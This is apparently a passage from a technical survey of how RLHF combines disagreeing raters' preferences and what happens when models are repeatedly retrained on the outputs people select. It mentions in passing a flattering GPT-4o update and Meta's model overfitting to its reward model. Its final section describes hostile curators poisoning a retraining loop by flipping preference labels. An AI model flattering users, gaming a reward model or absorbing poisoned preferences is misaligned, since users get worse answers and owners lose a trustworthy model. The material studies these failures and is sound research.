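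Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing for RLHF than for elections, because there are so many possible outputs and the result is a set of scores. That makes it hard to rig one particular answer, but a rater who favours the same slant on every prompt doesn't need to target a particular answer. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are perhaps more common problems than strategic raters. But poor incentives can also lead raters to misreport their preferences. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, so a contractor who wanted the job had a reason to report what the researchers would prefer. Taking the median rating doesn't protect against this, because the incentive pushes every rater in the same direction.

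## Would another way of combining preferences serve people better?

Even if every rater answers honestly, a comparison records which output a rater preferred but not how strongly. Suppose 100 raters all value output A 0.87 points more than output B, on the scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Each of them picks A 70.5% of the time. In a second group of 100, 80 raters value A 2 points more and pick it 88% of the time, while 20 value B 10 points more and almost never pick A. A also wins 70.5% of comparisons in this group, even though its members value B 0.4 points more on average.

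An owner that asks each rater one question can't tell these populations apart, however many raters it hires, because strengthening an already strong preference barely changes what people choose. Someone who values B 5 points more already picks it 99% of the time, so a 10-point preference looks almost the same. Halpern and colleagues explain that win rates reliably identify the output with the highest average welfare (the average value people place on it) only if the chance of choosing an output rises in a straight line with its advantage in value.

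### What a second comparison adds

An even split can also mean either that raters disagree or that they are all indifferent, and with one comparison per rater, the data look the same in both cases. Suppose one output is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Each wins half the comparisons and their average values are equal, but an owner that cares about equality should choose the output worth 2 to everyone. If the raters were all indifferent, the choice wouldn't matter.

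Asking the same rater again helps show whether raters disagree. Indifferent raters repeat their choice half the time, and raters with strong preferences nearly always do. In the 70.5% example, a rater from a united group picks A twice 50% of the time, while a rater drawn at random from a divided group does so 62% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that repeated answers from the same rater reveal lasting disagreement, whereas anonymous single comparisons reveal only which way the raters lean overall. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual kind of fitting, which minimises a loss summed over comparisons, can't reliably recover how widely preferences vary without information about who answered.

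The number of comparisons needed depends on what the owner can assume. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can identify the whole mix of preferences in a population, if each rater's values are a weighted sum of an output's known features and some mild further conditions hold. The result relies heavily on those features, because they let the owner learn something about other pairs of outputs from a rater's choice between one pair.

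Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, drop that assumption. They study the ranking of models by average value, and ask how often the same person must repeat the same comparison. If p is the person's chance of picking A, the Bradley-Terry gap in value is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term pᵏ is the chance of picking A k times in a row, so d repeats are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as long as values stay within fixed limits. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to detect. The more obvious method of estimating each person's gap within its known limits and averaging the results needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats,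 because the individual estimates are biased.

The logarithm is encouraging, but the repeats have to be independent, and a person who answers the same question five times will probably remember their earlier answers. Owners also rarely have that many answers per person. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

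### How much welfare can a rule lose?

An owner that can't find the best output might still get close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how close with what they call distortion. Each person values each output between 0 and 1. For each population, they divide the average welfare under the best available policy by the average welfare under the policy that a rule selects after seeing unlimited comparisons. The rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means some population gets only a third of the welfare it could have had.

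The answer depends on choice sharpness, τ, which measures how reliably people pick the output they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write β for it.) A person picks A over B with a chance given by the Bradley-Terry formula, using τ times the difference in value as the gap in scores. If each person provides one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\tau}}{1-e^{-\tau}}$$

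when there are many outputs. This is 1.08 at τ = 1, 2.5 at τ = 5 and 5.0 at τ = 10. Sharper choices make the limit worse because hesitation carries information. People who waver between two outputs reveal that they value them about equally, while people who never waver reveal only the order.

A numerical version of the proof shows why no rule can avoid this loss of welfare. Let τ be 5. One fifth of the population values output A at 1 and every other output at 0. The other four fifths value A at 0 and every other output at 0.1. A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with any other output, and a tiny change to the one-fifth share would make it exactly half. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the data can't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average value is 0.2, while every other output's is 0.08. A rule that has to guess among many outputs will therefore usually miss A, which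 would provide about 2.5 times as much welfare.

### Voting as a game between policies

The maximal lottery, the randomised policy from the previous section, is a rule that matches this limit exactly. It is easiest to understand as a game. Two players each name an output without seeing the other's choice. A randomly drawn rater says which output is better, and the player who named it wins.

In the 23-rater election from the first section, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. A player who always names the same output will lose to an opponent who names whatever beats it, so the safe strategy is to randomise. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of naming each output. The player has to break even against an opponent who always names A, always names B or always names C:

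$$7c - b = 0, \qquad a - 3c = 0, \qquad 3b - 7a = 0$$

So b is 7c and a is 3c. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the player names A 3/11 of the time (27%), B 7/11 (64%) and C 1/11 (9%). C, which came first under Borda count, gets the smallest share. B gets the largest because only A beats it, and an opponent who relies on A will lose heavily whenever the player names C.

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the same game to whole policies. It replaces the reward model's single score with a model that takes two outputs and predicts how many raters would prefer each, so the model can represent a cycle in raters' preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that the solution is the maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite list of outputs and no penalty for moving away from the base model.

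Nobody can list every possible output and solve the equations, so training approximates the solution by self-play. The language model generates outputs, the preference model compares them with outputs from earlier versions of the language model, and training makes the winning outputs more probable. In the 23-rater cycle, a model that mostly wrote A would learn to write C, then B, then A again. Successive versions may keep repeating this cycle, but with suitable updates their average approaches the lottery.

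The lottery can also reduce an output's share when a rater ranks it higher. Suppose one of the two raters who ranked the outputs C, B, A moves A up to second place. A now beats B by 3 votes, and the same equations give A 3/13, B 7/13 and C 3/13, so A's share falls from 27% to 23%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list this as a failing that Borda count doesn't have.

### Why Nash learning has the better guarantee

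The policy that solves the game never loses on average to any rival policy, including the one with the highest average welfare. Gölz and colleagues use this fact about votes to derive a result about welfare. The curve that links value to choices is steepest when two outputs are nearly equal in value, so votes reflect small preferences almost in full and understate large ones. In the worst case, the best policy gives a few people a large gain while many others lose a little. D(τ) is exactly the curve's steepest slope divided by its average slope between no preference and the strongest possible one. Nash learning therefore never does worse than D(τ), the limit that applies to every rule with the same data.

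Standard training, with no penalty for moving away from the base model, picks the Borda winner. The proof for Borda count must apply the argument twice, because Borda count ranks two outputs by how each fares against other outputs. The proof guarantees a distortion of at most D(τ)², or 25 at τ = 10. Gölz and colleagues also show that for large τ the worst case is at least about τ, twice the best possible, so the true worst case lies between these two bounds.

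Collecting more comparisons from each person would not help either method. The same limit applies to any rule that gives an output no more than an equal share of the probability when it loses a head-to-head majority vote against every other output. Both Borda count and maximal lotteries do this. To do better, an owner would have to use the pattern in each person's answers, and sometimes favour an output that loses to all the others.

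The two methods differ more when the policy has to stay near a base model, as it does in practice. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy that moves no further from the base model. Standard training can lose exponentially more as τ grows. Take τ = 5 again, and suppose people value three outputs as follows:

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
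| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C easily beats both A and B, but B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 3.2%. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, standard training scores B above A, although 71% of people would choose A over B if asked directly. This does no harm while the model can write C. But if the base model hardly ever writes C and the penalty stops training from changing that, the trained model writes B rather than A. Average welfare is then 0.03, whereas A would have given 0.19.

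This failure can occur only when the outputs people compared differ from those the model writes. An owner that collects new comparisons of its own model's drafts is therefore less exposed to it than one that reuses a public dataset. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can perform when the two sets of outputs match.

They also apply their bounds to leaderboards like Chatbot Arena, which fit the same Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. The top-ranked AI model could in principle be far less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it, especially because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

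### The same raters under seven rules

These guarantees concern worst cases, so a rule with a better guarantee can still do worse for a particular population. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked the outputs A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. Suppose the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, and the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.6 and A at 0. Suppose also that everyone always chooses the output they value more, and that training follows each rule fully, with no pull from the base model.

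| Rule | What the model writes | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Nash learning | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Highest average welfare | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Highest average with neither group below 0.6 | A 20%, B 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | A 33%, B 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
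| Each group's favourite in proportion to its size | A 60%, B 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| A separate policy for each group | A to the 60%, B to the 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nash learning produces the lowest average here. Standard training produces the highest average that a single policy can achieve, but only by luck. If the 60% valued B at 0.1, A would have the higher average (0.6 versus 0.46), but standard training would still pick B because nobody's choices would have changed.

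### Protecting the people who lose most

Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever group of raters it serves worst. In the example, it mixes A and B until both groups are equally satisfied. Its main drawback is that a group's size doesn't matter. If the 40% shrank to 1% of raters, the model would still write B two thirds of the time, although 99% of raters preferred A. Whoever defines the groups also has a great deal of influence over the result.

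A milder protection is to maximise average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a set floor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses this rule, assuming that each person's values are a weighted sum of features. A model's effect on everyone can then be described by one list of numbers, its average effect on each feature, and finding the best model becomes a standard optimisation problem. The paper proves that a floor works by giving extra weight to exactly those people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, the floor of 0.6 has the same effect as raising the larger group's weight from 0.6 to 0.8, at which point A and B tie.

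Setting the floor at the highest level everyone can get at once gives the max-min result, and removing the floor gives the highest average. Other welfare functions fall in between. For instance, maximising the product of everyone's values gives the same 20–80 mix here as the floor of 0.6.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on real choices, including those of 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset. They described the outputs by 15 features and estimated how much weight each rater gave each feature. Under both standard training and the highest-average rule, some raters ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between outputs at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the reduction was due to a small number of raters whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's. The researchers calculated these effects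 from estimated preferences and did not ask raters to use a retrained model, so the results depend on how well the 15 features capture what people want.

Floors and weights make the owner's choice of rule explicit. They also give power to whoever sets them, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge, though an owner already sets implicit weights when it decides whom to hire as raters.

### Giving each view its share

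Under a proportional rule, the model would give each answer in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. The exact version picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite answer, a method social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model can reproduce the average effects of this method without storing everybody's preferences. Raters gain nothing by lying, because a lie only gets them an answer they like less when they are picked.

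Exact proportionality, however, needs more information than pooled pairwise comparisons provide. Suppose half the raters rank three outputs A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair. They would also split 50–50 on every pair if half ranked the outputs B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. Half the raters put A first in the first case and none do in the second, but the pooled comparisons are identical.

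Kim and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit on the share of raters who rank each output first. That share can't exceed the output's worst result in any head-to-head comparison, because the raters who rank it first choose it every time. Their rule gives each output a probability proportional to its limit. In the 60–40 example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the rule recovers the true shares. When every pair splits 50–50, the rule gives each output a probability of one third, including the one that nobody ranked first.

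Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability of being chosen by its share of first places and took the lowest ratio. This was 0.49 for their rule and 0 for both standard training and Nash learning. The proportional policy's choices were less popular, winning 60% of comparisons against a film drawn at random, compared with 78% for standard training and 77% for Nash learning. A setting in the method lets the owner adjust the balance between proportionality and popularity, but they prove that no rule can both guarantee a proportional share and always choose a Condorcet winner.

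The language-model results are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated raters. Proportionality rose from 0.00 with DPO to 0.09 with their method, so at least one colour still got less than a tenth of its proportional share. The win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On general prompts where simulated raters differed over style, proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50 with hardly any loss in win rate. GPT-4.1 supplied those preferences and classified the trained model's replies.

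Proportionality suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 10% of raters believe that a harmless vaccine is dangerous, few people would want a model to repeat the claim in one in ten conversations. Following a randomly chosen rater can also lose almost all the available welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in their four datasets, which also covered kidney allocation, food donations and moral dilemmas.

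An owner can instead keep the disagreement inside the reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to do this, which four of them published in 2025. It fits a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight and a consistent ranking. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should have about 70% of the total weight. In the 60–40 example, one model with weight 0.6 would rank A first and another with weight 0.4 would rank B first. But several ensembles can match the same comparisons, as the 50–50 example shows.

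An ensemble also lets the owner choose the rule later. The owner could draw a member at random for each answer, which gives the proportional result in the table. The owner could also show the user answers from several members side by side, combine them into one statement, or select the member that best fits the user.

### Does personalisation avoid the problem?

In the example, matching the answer to the user gives everyone their favourite, which no single policy can do. Training a model from scratch for every user would need far more comparisons than most people provide. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead share most of the learning across users and represent each user by a few numbers, such as weights on a common set of reward models. A handful of choices is enough to estimate these numbers.

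Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) personalise by group in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. People belong to several groups at once, and with six groups, training a policy for every combination could mean 64 separate problems. Their method instead keeps one policy per group and answers each user with a mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it adjusts the policies and their weights according to which output won. With enough comparisons, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. If a group's members share a favourite that the model is free to write, the distortion approaches 1.

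They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the group method, 1.28 when Nash learning served everyone from the same policy, and 1.12 when a policy chose coffees uniformly at random. Nash learning therefore served the worst-off group worse than random choice did, even though it raised welfare across the population. In another test, a language model playing 16 personas rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The figures were 1.07 for the group method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and neither test involved a model that writes its own answers.

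Personalisation works best when an answer affects only the person who reads it. Many outputs, such as persuasive posts, job references and decisions about who gets a donated kidney, also affect other people. In the 60–40 example, suppose that reading answer A leads the 60% to act in ways that reduce the welfare of each of the 40%. If that reduction is more than 0.75, average welfare is higher when everyone gets B than when each group gets its favourite. Someone then has to weigh one group's gain against the other's loss, which personalisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

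The owner also decides how far personalisation can go. People who disagree about the fixed rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, can't each have their own version. The owner also has to choose one default for all new users, since the model has no information about them yet.

Getting exactly the answers they like may leave users worse off. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it for that reason. Users' early approval of the flattering GPT-4o update also suggests that people can like answers that don't serve them well.

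Some commercial chatbots already adapt to the account holder through custom instructions and persistent memory, as Brodkey and colleagues point out. These features give a trained model information about its user, but they don't change how the owner combined raters' choices in training. None of these studies names a commercial model trained with Nash learning, max-min, proportional or calibrated-ensemble methods. That is only weak evidence that no major developer uses one, because companies publish few details about how they handle disagreement. Halpern and colleagues do document prominent systems that depart from Borda count by taking a majority vote before fitting.

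## What happens when a model is retrained on the outputs people choose?

When an owner repeatedly retrains a model on the outputs people choose, it applies its voting rule again each round to outputs that the previous round made more common. A small advantage can therefore compound until one kind of output crowds out the rest. How far this goes depends on how much older data the owner keeps and how many outputs each person sees before picking one.

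Model collapse is a different problem, which arises when developers train each new model on the previous model's outputs without selecting among them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) cites studies by Shumailov, Alemohammad and their colleagues in which such outputs degraded catastrophically. Keeping the original data in the training set helps because it still contains rare outputs that each round's sample misses.

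### How close real systems come to the loop

The image generator Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt, and they ask for a larger version of their favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these favourites, so a developer that trains on it is training on Midjourney users' choices.

Among text models, Meta's AI characters come close to this kind of retraining. According to Nie and colleagues, Meta rebuilt part of the training data for each update by rejection sampling on recent user conversations, keeping the best-scoring draft only if its score passed a threshold. But Meta trained every version from the same Llama 3.1 model and mixed in some of Llama's older training data, which would tend to pull each version back towards that original model. Some of the drafts also came from larger models that Meta never released.

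Meta learned to limit how far it optimised the model in a single round. Its reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta tested version 12 on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model, and capped this win rate at 65% for later versions.

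This is one company's account of 15 versions, so it can't show how common such loops are. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies a more complex loop, in which models train on each other's selected outputs. The next section considers another, in which an owner and the public select in turn.

### One round of selection

Suppose a person sees K outputs that the current model produced independently. She picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where r(x) is the value she places on output x. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The owner then trains the next model to produce each output as often as people picked it.

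An output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a selection weight:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_2)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}\right]$$

The average is over the other K − 1 outputs in the pool. Without the K, the fraction is the chance that the person picks x when it is in the pool. The K is there because x has K chances to be in the pool. The weight is above 1 for outputs that people pick more often than they would at random, and it never exceeds K. When people choose between two outputs, an output's probability can therefore at most double in one round.

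In a very large pool, the sum in the denominator comes close to K times the average of $e^{r}$ over the model's outputs. The K cancels, leaving

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 10% and everyone values it 1 point more than all the others. After one round with a large pool, its probability is 0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9), or 23%. It reaches 69% after three rounds and 94% after five. Smaller pools slow this down. With Midjourney's four images, the probability would rise to 18% after one round. With pairs, it would reach 14% after one round, 47% after five and over 95% after eleven.

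The large-pool formula is the same as the formula for the ideal RLHF policy with an optimisation strength of 1. Repeating it t times multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescales, so t rounds of the loop are equivalent to one pass of RLHF with an optimisation strength of t. Ferbach and colleagues write this as β = 1/t, because their β is the weight on the penalty. They call the connection surprising, because the owner in the loop only trains the model to imitate the outputs people picked, without fitting a reward model or seeing the outputs they rejected.

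They also prove that if everyone shares the same values and the owner trains only on selected outputs, the loop ends with all the probability on the highest-valued outputs that the original model could produce, in their original proportions. The average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$, so the loop improves fastest while the model's outputs still differ a lot in value, and stops only when they are all equally good. The proof assumes that each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies of the selected outputs, which a real model only approximates.

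Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, and simulated choices selected 2,500 for retraining. When the simulated chooser valued a picture by how much it looked like an aeroplane to an image classifier, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. A second test showed that retraining can also amplify a preference nobody intended to express. The chooser valued pictures by how confident the classifier was about them, whatever the class, yet the classes' shares of the output grew steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier recognised some classes more easily than others.

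### What reference data changes

Owners can counteract this concentration by adding reference data, such as human text or the original model's outputs, in every round. If reference data makes up a share α of the training data, each output's new probability is α times its share of the reference data, plus (1 − α) times the probability that selection alone would give it. If α is one half, an output that makes up 10% of the reference data always keeps a probability of at least 5%.

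In the earlier example, suppose the reference data comes from the original model, so the favoured output makes up 10% of it. With a large pool, the favoured output's share now settles at 34% if α is one half, and at 86% if α is one tenth. Reference data preserves some variety in both cases, but the favoured output still dominates when α is small. Reference data also preserved variety in the CIFAR-10 test with the confident classifier. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the ten classes stayed roughly equally common, while the average value of the pictures rose at first and then levelled off.

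Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that a loop with enough reference data settles down. If

$$\alpha > \frac{K-1}{K}$$

the model converges to a single distribution, whatever distribution it started from, and its distance from that distribution shrinks by at least a factor of K(1 − α) in each round. Reference data has to make up more than half of the training data if people choose between pairs, more than 75% if they choose among four outputs, and more than 90% if they choose among ten.

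Those shares are high, but falling below them may be harmless. Zhao and colleagues don't establish what happens below them, but they do prove that with an unlimited pool, any positive share of reference data is enough, provided that the data includes some of the highest-valued outputs and a few technical conditions hold. It would be odd if a pool of 100 needed 99% reference data and an infinite pool needed almost none, so the threshold probably reflects the method of proof more than a point at which real loops fail.

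Reference data also makes the result less sensitive to small changes in what people value. Suppose two equally good outputs start at 50% each. Without reference data, they stay there, but if one becomes better by 0.01, it eventually replaces the other completely, although with large pools it needs about 460 rounds to reach 99%. If a tenth of the training data is reference data split evenly between the two, the better output settles at 52%. Zhao and colleagues prove in general that the loop is unstable to such changes without reference data and, under the conditions they set, stable with it.

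### The same disagreement, three results

In the cases so far, everyone agrees about which outputs are better. When people disagree, the result of repeated retraining depends on how each round accounts for their disagreement.

Suppose 20% of people value output A at 1 and output B at 3, while the other 80% value A at 1 and B at 0. This population is invented, and the results that follow are new calculations from the published formulas, not figures from the papers.

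In a one-pass pipeline, raters compare answers A and B. The smaller group picks B 88% of the time and the larger group picks it 27% of the time, so B wins 39% of all comparisons. The fitted reward model scores A 0.44 points higher than B, and strong optimisation makes the policy always answer A.

Zhao and colleagues represent disagreement as random noise that is independent for each output in the pool. This is like having a different person rate each output, then picking one based on how enthusiastic those people are. With a large pool, an output's chance of being picked depends on the average of $e^{r}$ across the population. This average is e, or 2.72, for A and 0.2e³ + 0.8, or 4.82, for B, so B's odds against A rise by a factor of 1.77 in every round. If the two start level, B has 95% of the probability after five rounds and eventually takes all of it, even though most people prefer A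 and A has the higher average value (1 against 0.6). Exponentiating the values makes the enthusiasm of a few outweigh the mild dislike of many. Something similar might happen on a social network where different people see each post and the most enthusiastic reactions decide which posts spread.

The third possibility is that one person looks at the whole pool and makes one pick. With large pools, the update for a population of several groups is

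$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \sum_i w_i\,\frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_i}]}$$

where w is a group's share of the population. Now the loop keeps both outputs. If they start level, B falls to 39% after one round and 23% after five, then settles at 19%, with A at 81%. At that point the smaller group picks B 64% of the time and the larger group 8% of the time, which together make up exactly the 19% of picks needed to keep B where it is.

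B's share also grows by a factor of about 1.77 per round in this loop while B is rare. But each person contributes one pick, so the 20% can supply at most 20% of the next model's selected data, however strongly they feel. Under independent noise, their influence has no such limit.

If a and b are the probabilities of A and B, the whole-pool loop settles on the mixture that maximises

$$(2.72\,a + 20.09\,b)^{0.2} \times (2.72\,a + b)^{0.8}$$

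The first bracket is the smaller group's average exponentiated value, and the second is the larger group's. The exponents are the groups' shares of the population. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 0.191. Economists use a product like this, called a weighted Nash product, as a compromise between maximising total welfare and protecting the worst off.

The proof that the loop finds this maximum comes from research on public spending. In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) study donors who repeatedly redistribute their contributions, giving each project money in proportion to the share of their satisfaction it provided in the previous round. This update has the same form as the loop's, with contributions in place of group sizes and spending in place of probabilities. Brandl and colleagues prove that it converges to the highest Nash product if every project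 starts with some money, and they credit the result to Thomas Cover's 1984 work on investment portfolios.

Brandl and colleagues also prove that the Nash product spends each donor's money only on projects that the donor values above zero. This guarantee doesn't protect anyone in the retraining loop, because exponentiated values are always above zero, so every output counts as acceptable to everyone. A minority's preferred output can therefore disappear entirely. If the 20% valued B at 2 instead of 3, they would prefer B to A just as strongly as the 80% prefer A to B, and B would disappear. With these group sizes, B survives only if the 20% prefer it by more than about 1.26 points.

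### Small pools favour the majority

The 19% also depends on very large pools. When people choose between pairs instead, an output becomes more common only if it wins more than half of its comparisons. B wins 39%, so it doesn't become more common.

| How A and B compete | B's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| One-pass reward training, strong optimisation | 0% |
| Loop, a different person values each output, very large pool | 100% |
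| Loop, one person picks from 2 to 5 outputs | 0% |
| Loop, one person picks from 10 outputs | 14% |
| Loop, one person picks from a very large pool | 19% |

Larger pools speed up concentration when everyone agrees, but help a minority keep its favourite when people disagree. Suppose people always pick their favourite from a pool of K outputs, and a minority with a share q of the population favours an output that has become rare. That output is about K times as likely to appear in a pool as it would be if people saw one output at a time, and the minority picks it whenever they see it. Each round therefore multiplies its probability by about qK, so it recovers only if K is larger than 1/q. A minority of 20% needs to see more than five outputs at a time, and a minority of 10% more than ten. Midjourney's four images would be too few for either.

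These results also hold only if the owner trains on the outputs people pick themselves. If the owner instead fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons and uses that model to pick, as Meta largely did, this removes people's disagreement before the loop starts. The reward model scores A 0.44 points higher in every pool, so A takes over whatever the pool size.

### When several preferences survive

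*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies the whole-pool loop in general. In each selection, one set of values applies with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. This q can stand for the size of a group of users, or for how much influence an owner decides to give a preference.

They prove that the loop ends up producing only outputs that are nearly ideal under one set of values or the other, and that neither kind vanishes if the two sets of values are different enough. The result holds under several conditions:

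- The pool is very large, and each new model reproduces the picks exactly.
- The outputs that are nearly ideal under one set of values don't overlap with those that are nearly ideal under the other, and the original model produces some of each.
- All other outputs lose probability in every round.
- People who hold one set of values place a much lower value on the other side's favourites.

If the last condition holds only partly, some people pick the other side's favourites, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. Their bounds show how far leakage can move the final shares from q and 1 − q. In the A/B example, the bounds put B's share between 7% and 32%. As leakage disappears, the shares approach q and 1 − q.

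They describe this result as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to define a fair compromise in negotiations. Each side's gain is how much better off it is than if the other side's favourites took all the probability. They raise the first side's gain to the power q and the second's to the power 1 − q, multiply the two, and prove that the product is largest when the first side's favourites get a share q of the probability.

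The theorem is correct but establishes less about fairness than its name suggests. Each side's gain is proportional to its favourites' share, so the bargaining solution is q no matter how much either side cares. In the A/B example, the solution gives B 20%, close to the loop's 19%. If the smaller group valued B at 2, the solution would still give B 20%, but the loop would give B nothing. The theorem describes the loop well only when leakage is small, and in that case it mainly shows that influence over the picks becomes influence over the model.

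Their experiments support the broad claim that several preferences can prevent collapse. Using CIFAR-10 again, they let simulated choosers favour different classes of picture, then used entropy to measure how evenly the model's output was spread over the ten classes. Entropy is 0 if every picture belongs to one class and 2.30 if all ten are equally common. It was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally weighted ones and 1.69 with five. A standard measure of image quality also improved as they added preferences.

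Entropy was much lower when the two preferences had unequal weights. It was 0.79 with a 60–40 weighting and only 0.04 with 70–30, which means that a single class made up more than 99% of the pictures. According to the theory, two clearly distinct preferences weighted 70–30 should settle near a 70–30 split, with an entropy of about 0.61. Falahati and colleagues describe such results as partial collapse towards the dominant preference. Small pools could be one reason, since under the rule above a 30% minority needs to see more than three outputs at a time. Rare pictures could also have been lost by chance.

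In a smaller test on text, GPT-2 was repeatedly retrained on its own outputs while two simulated preferences favoured different lengths. The outputs stayed more varied in length when the two target lengths were further apart. In a test on artificial data, the outputs stayed in two separate clusters when the preferred points were far apart, but collapsed to a compromise when the points were close together.

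All of these preferences were formulas or classifiers, and they stayed fixed from round to round. Real users may come to like what a model keeps showing them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility, which a later section discusses. A separate section covers losses of variety in real language models.

### When some of the selectors are hostile

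A model retrained on the outputs people choose can also learn from people who want to damage it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that hires people to use a competitor's product and pick outputs that genuine users dislike.

With large pools, their update is the whole-pool formula for two groups, with the hostile users as the second group. Write φ for the share of hostile picks, r for genuine users' values and s for the values that the hostile picks imitate. The update then changes the genuine users' average $e^{r}$ in one round by

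$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{s})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{s}]}$$

The first term is the improvement from genuine picks, and it is never negative. The second depends on the covariance. If hostile users tend to pick outputs that genuine users also like, the covariance is positive and the model still improves for genuine users in that round. If they tend to pick outputs that genuine users dislike, the covariance is negative and the model may improve or get worse, depending on which term is larger in magnitude. Wei and Zhang prove bounds built from the same two terms for any pool size.

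Wei and Zhang also state that if the covariance is positive, genuine users' average converges to its maximum. This holds only if the covariance stays positive, and it may not. Suppose genuine and hostile users both dislike output C, but genuine users like A best and hostile users pick B most often. While C is common, the two groups' values rise and fall together. Once retraining has removed C, their values move in opposite directions and the covariance becomes negative.

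In their main experiment, simulated users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first. In each round, the image model generated 50,000 pictures and retrained on 25,000 selected ones. When the selection followed the users' true preferences, the model produced more and more aeroplanes. The researchers then attacked this process by reversing the preferences recorded for 20% of the pairs of pictures used to guide the selection. When they chose these pairs at random, the model still produced a fair number of aeroplanes and cars, although results varied a lot between runs. When an algorithm chose the pairs that would do the most damage, the model mostly produced classes near the bottom of the users' ranking, such as horses and ships.

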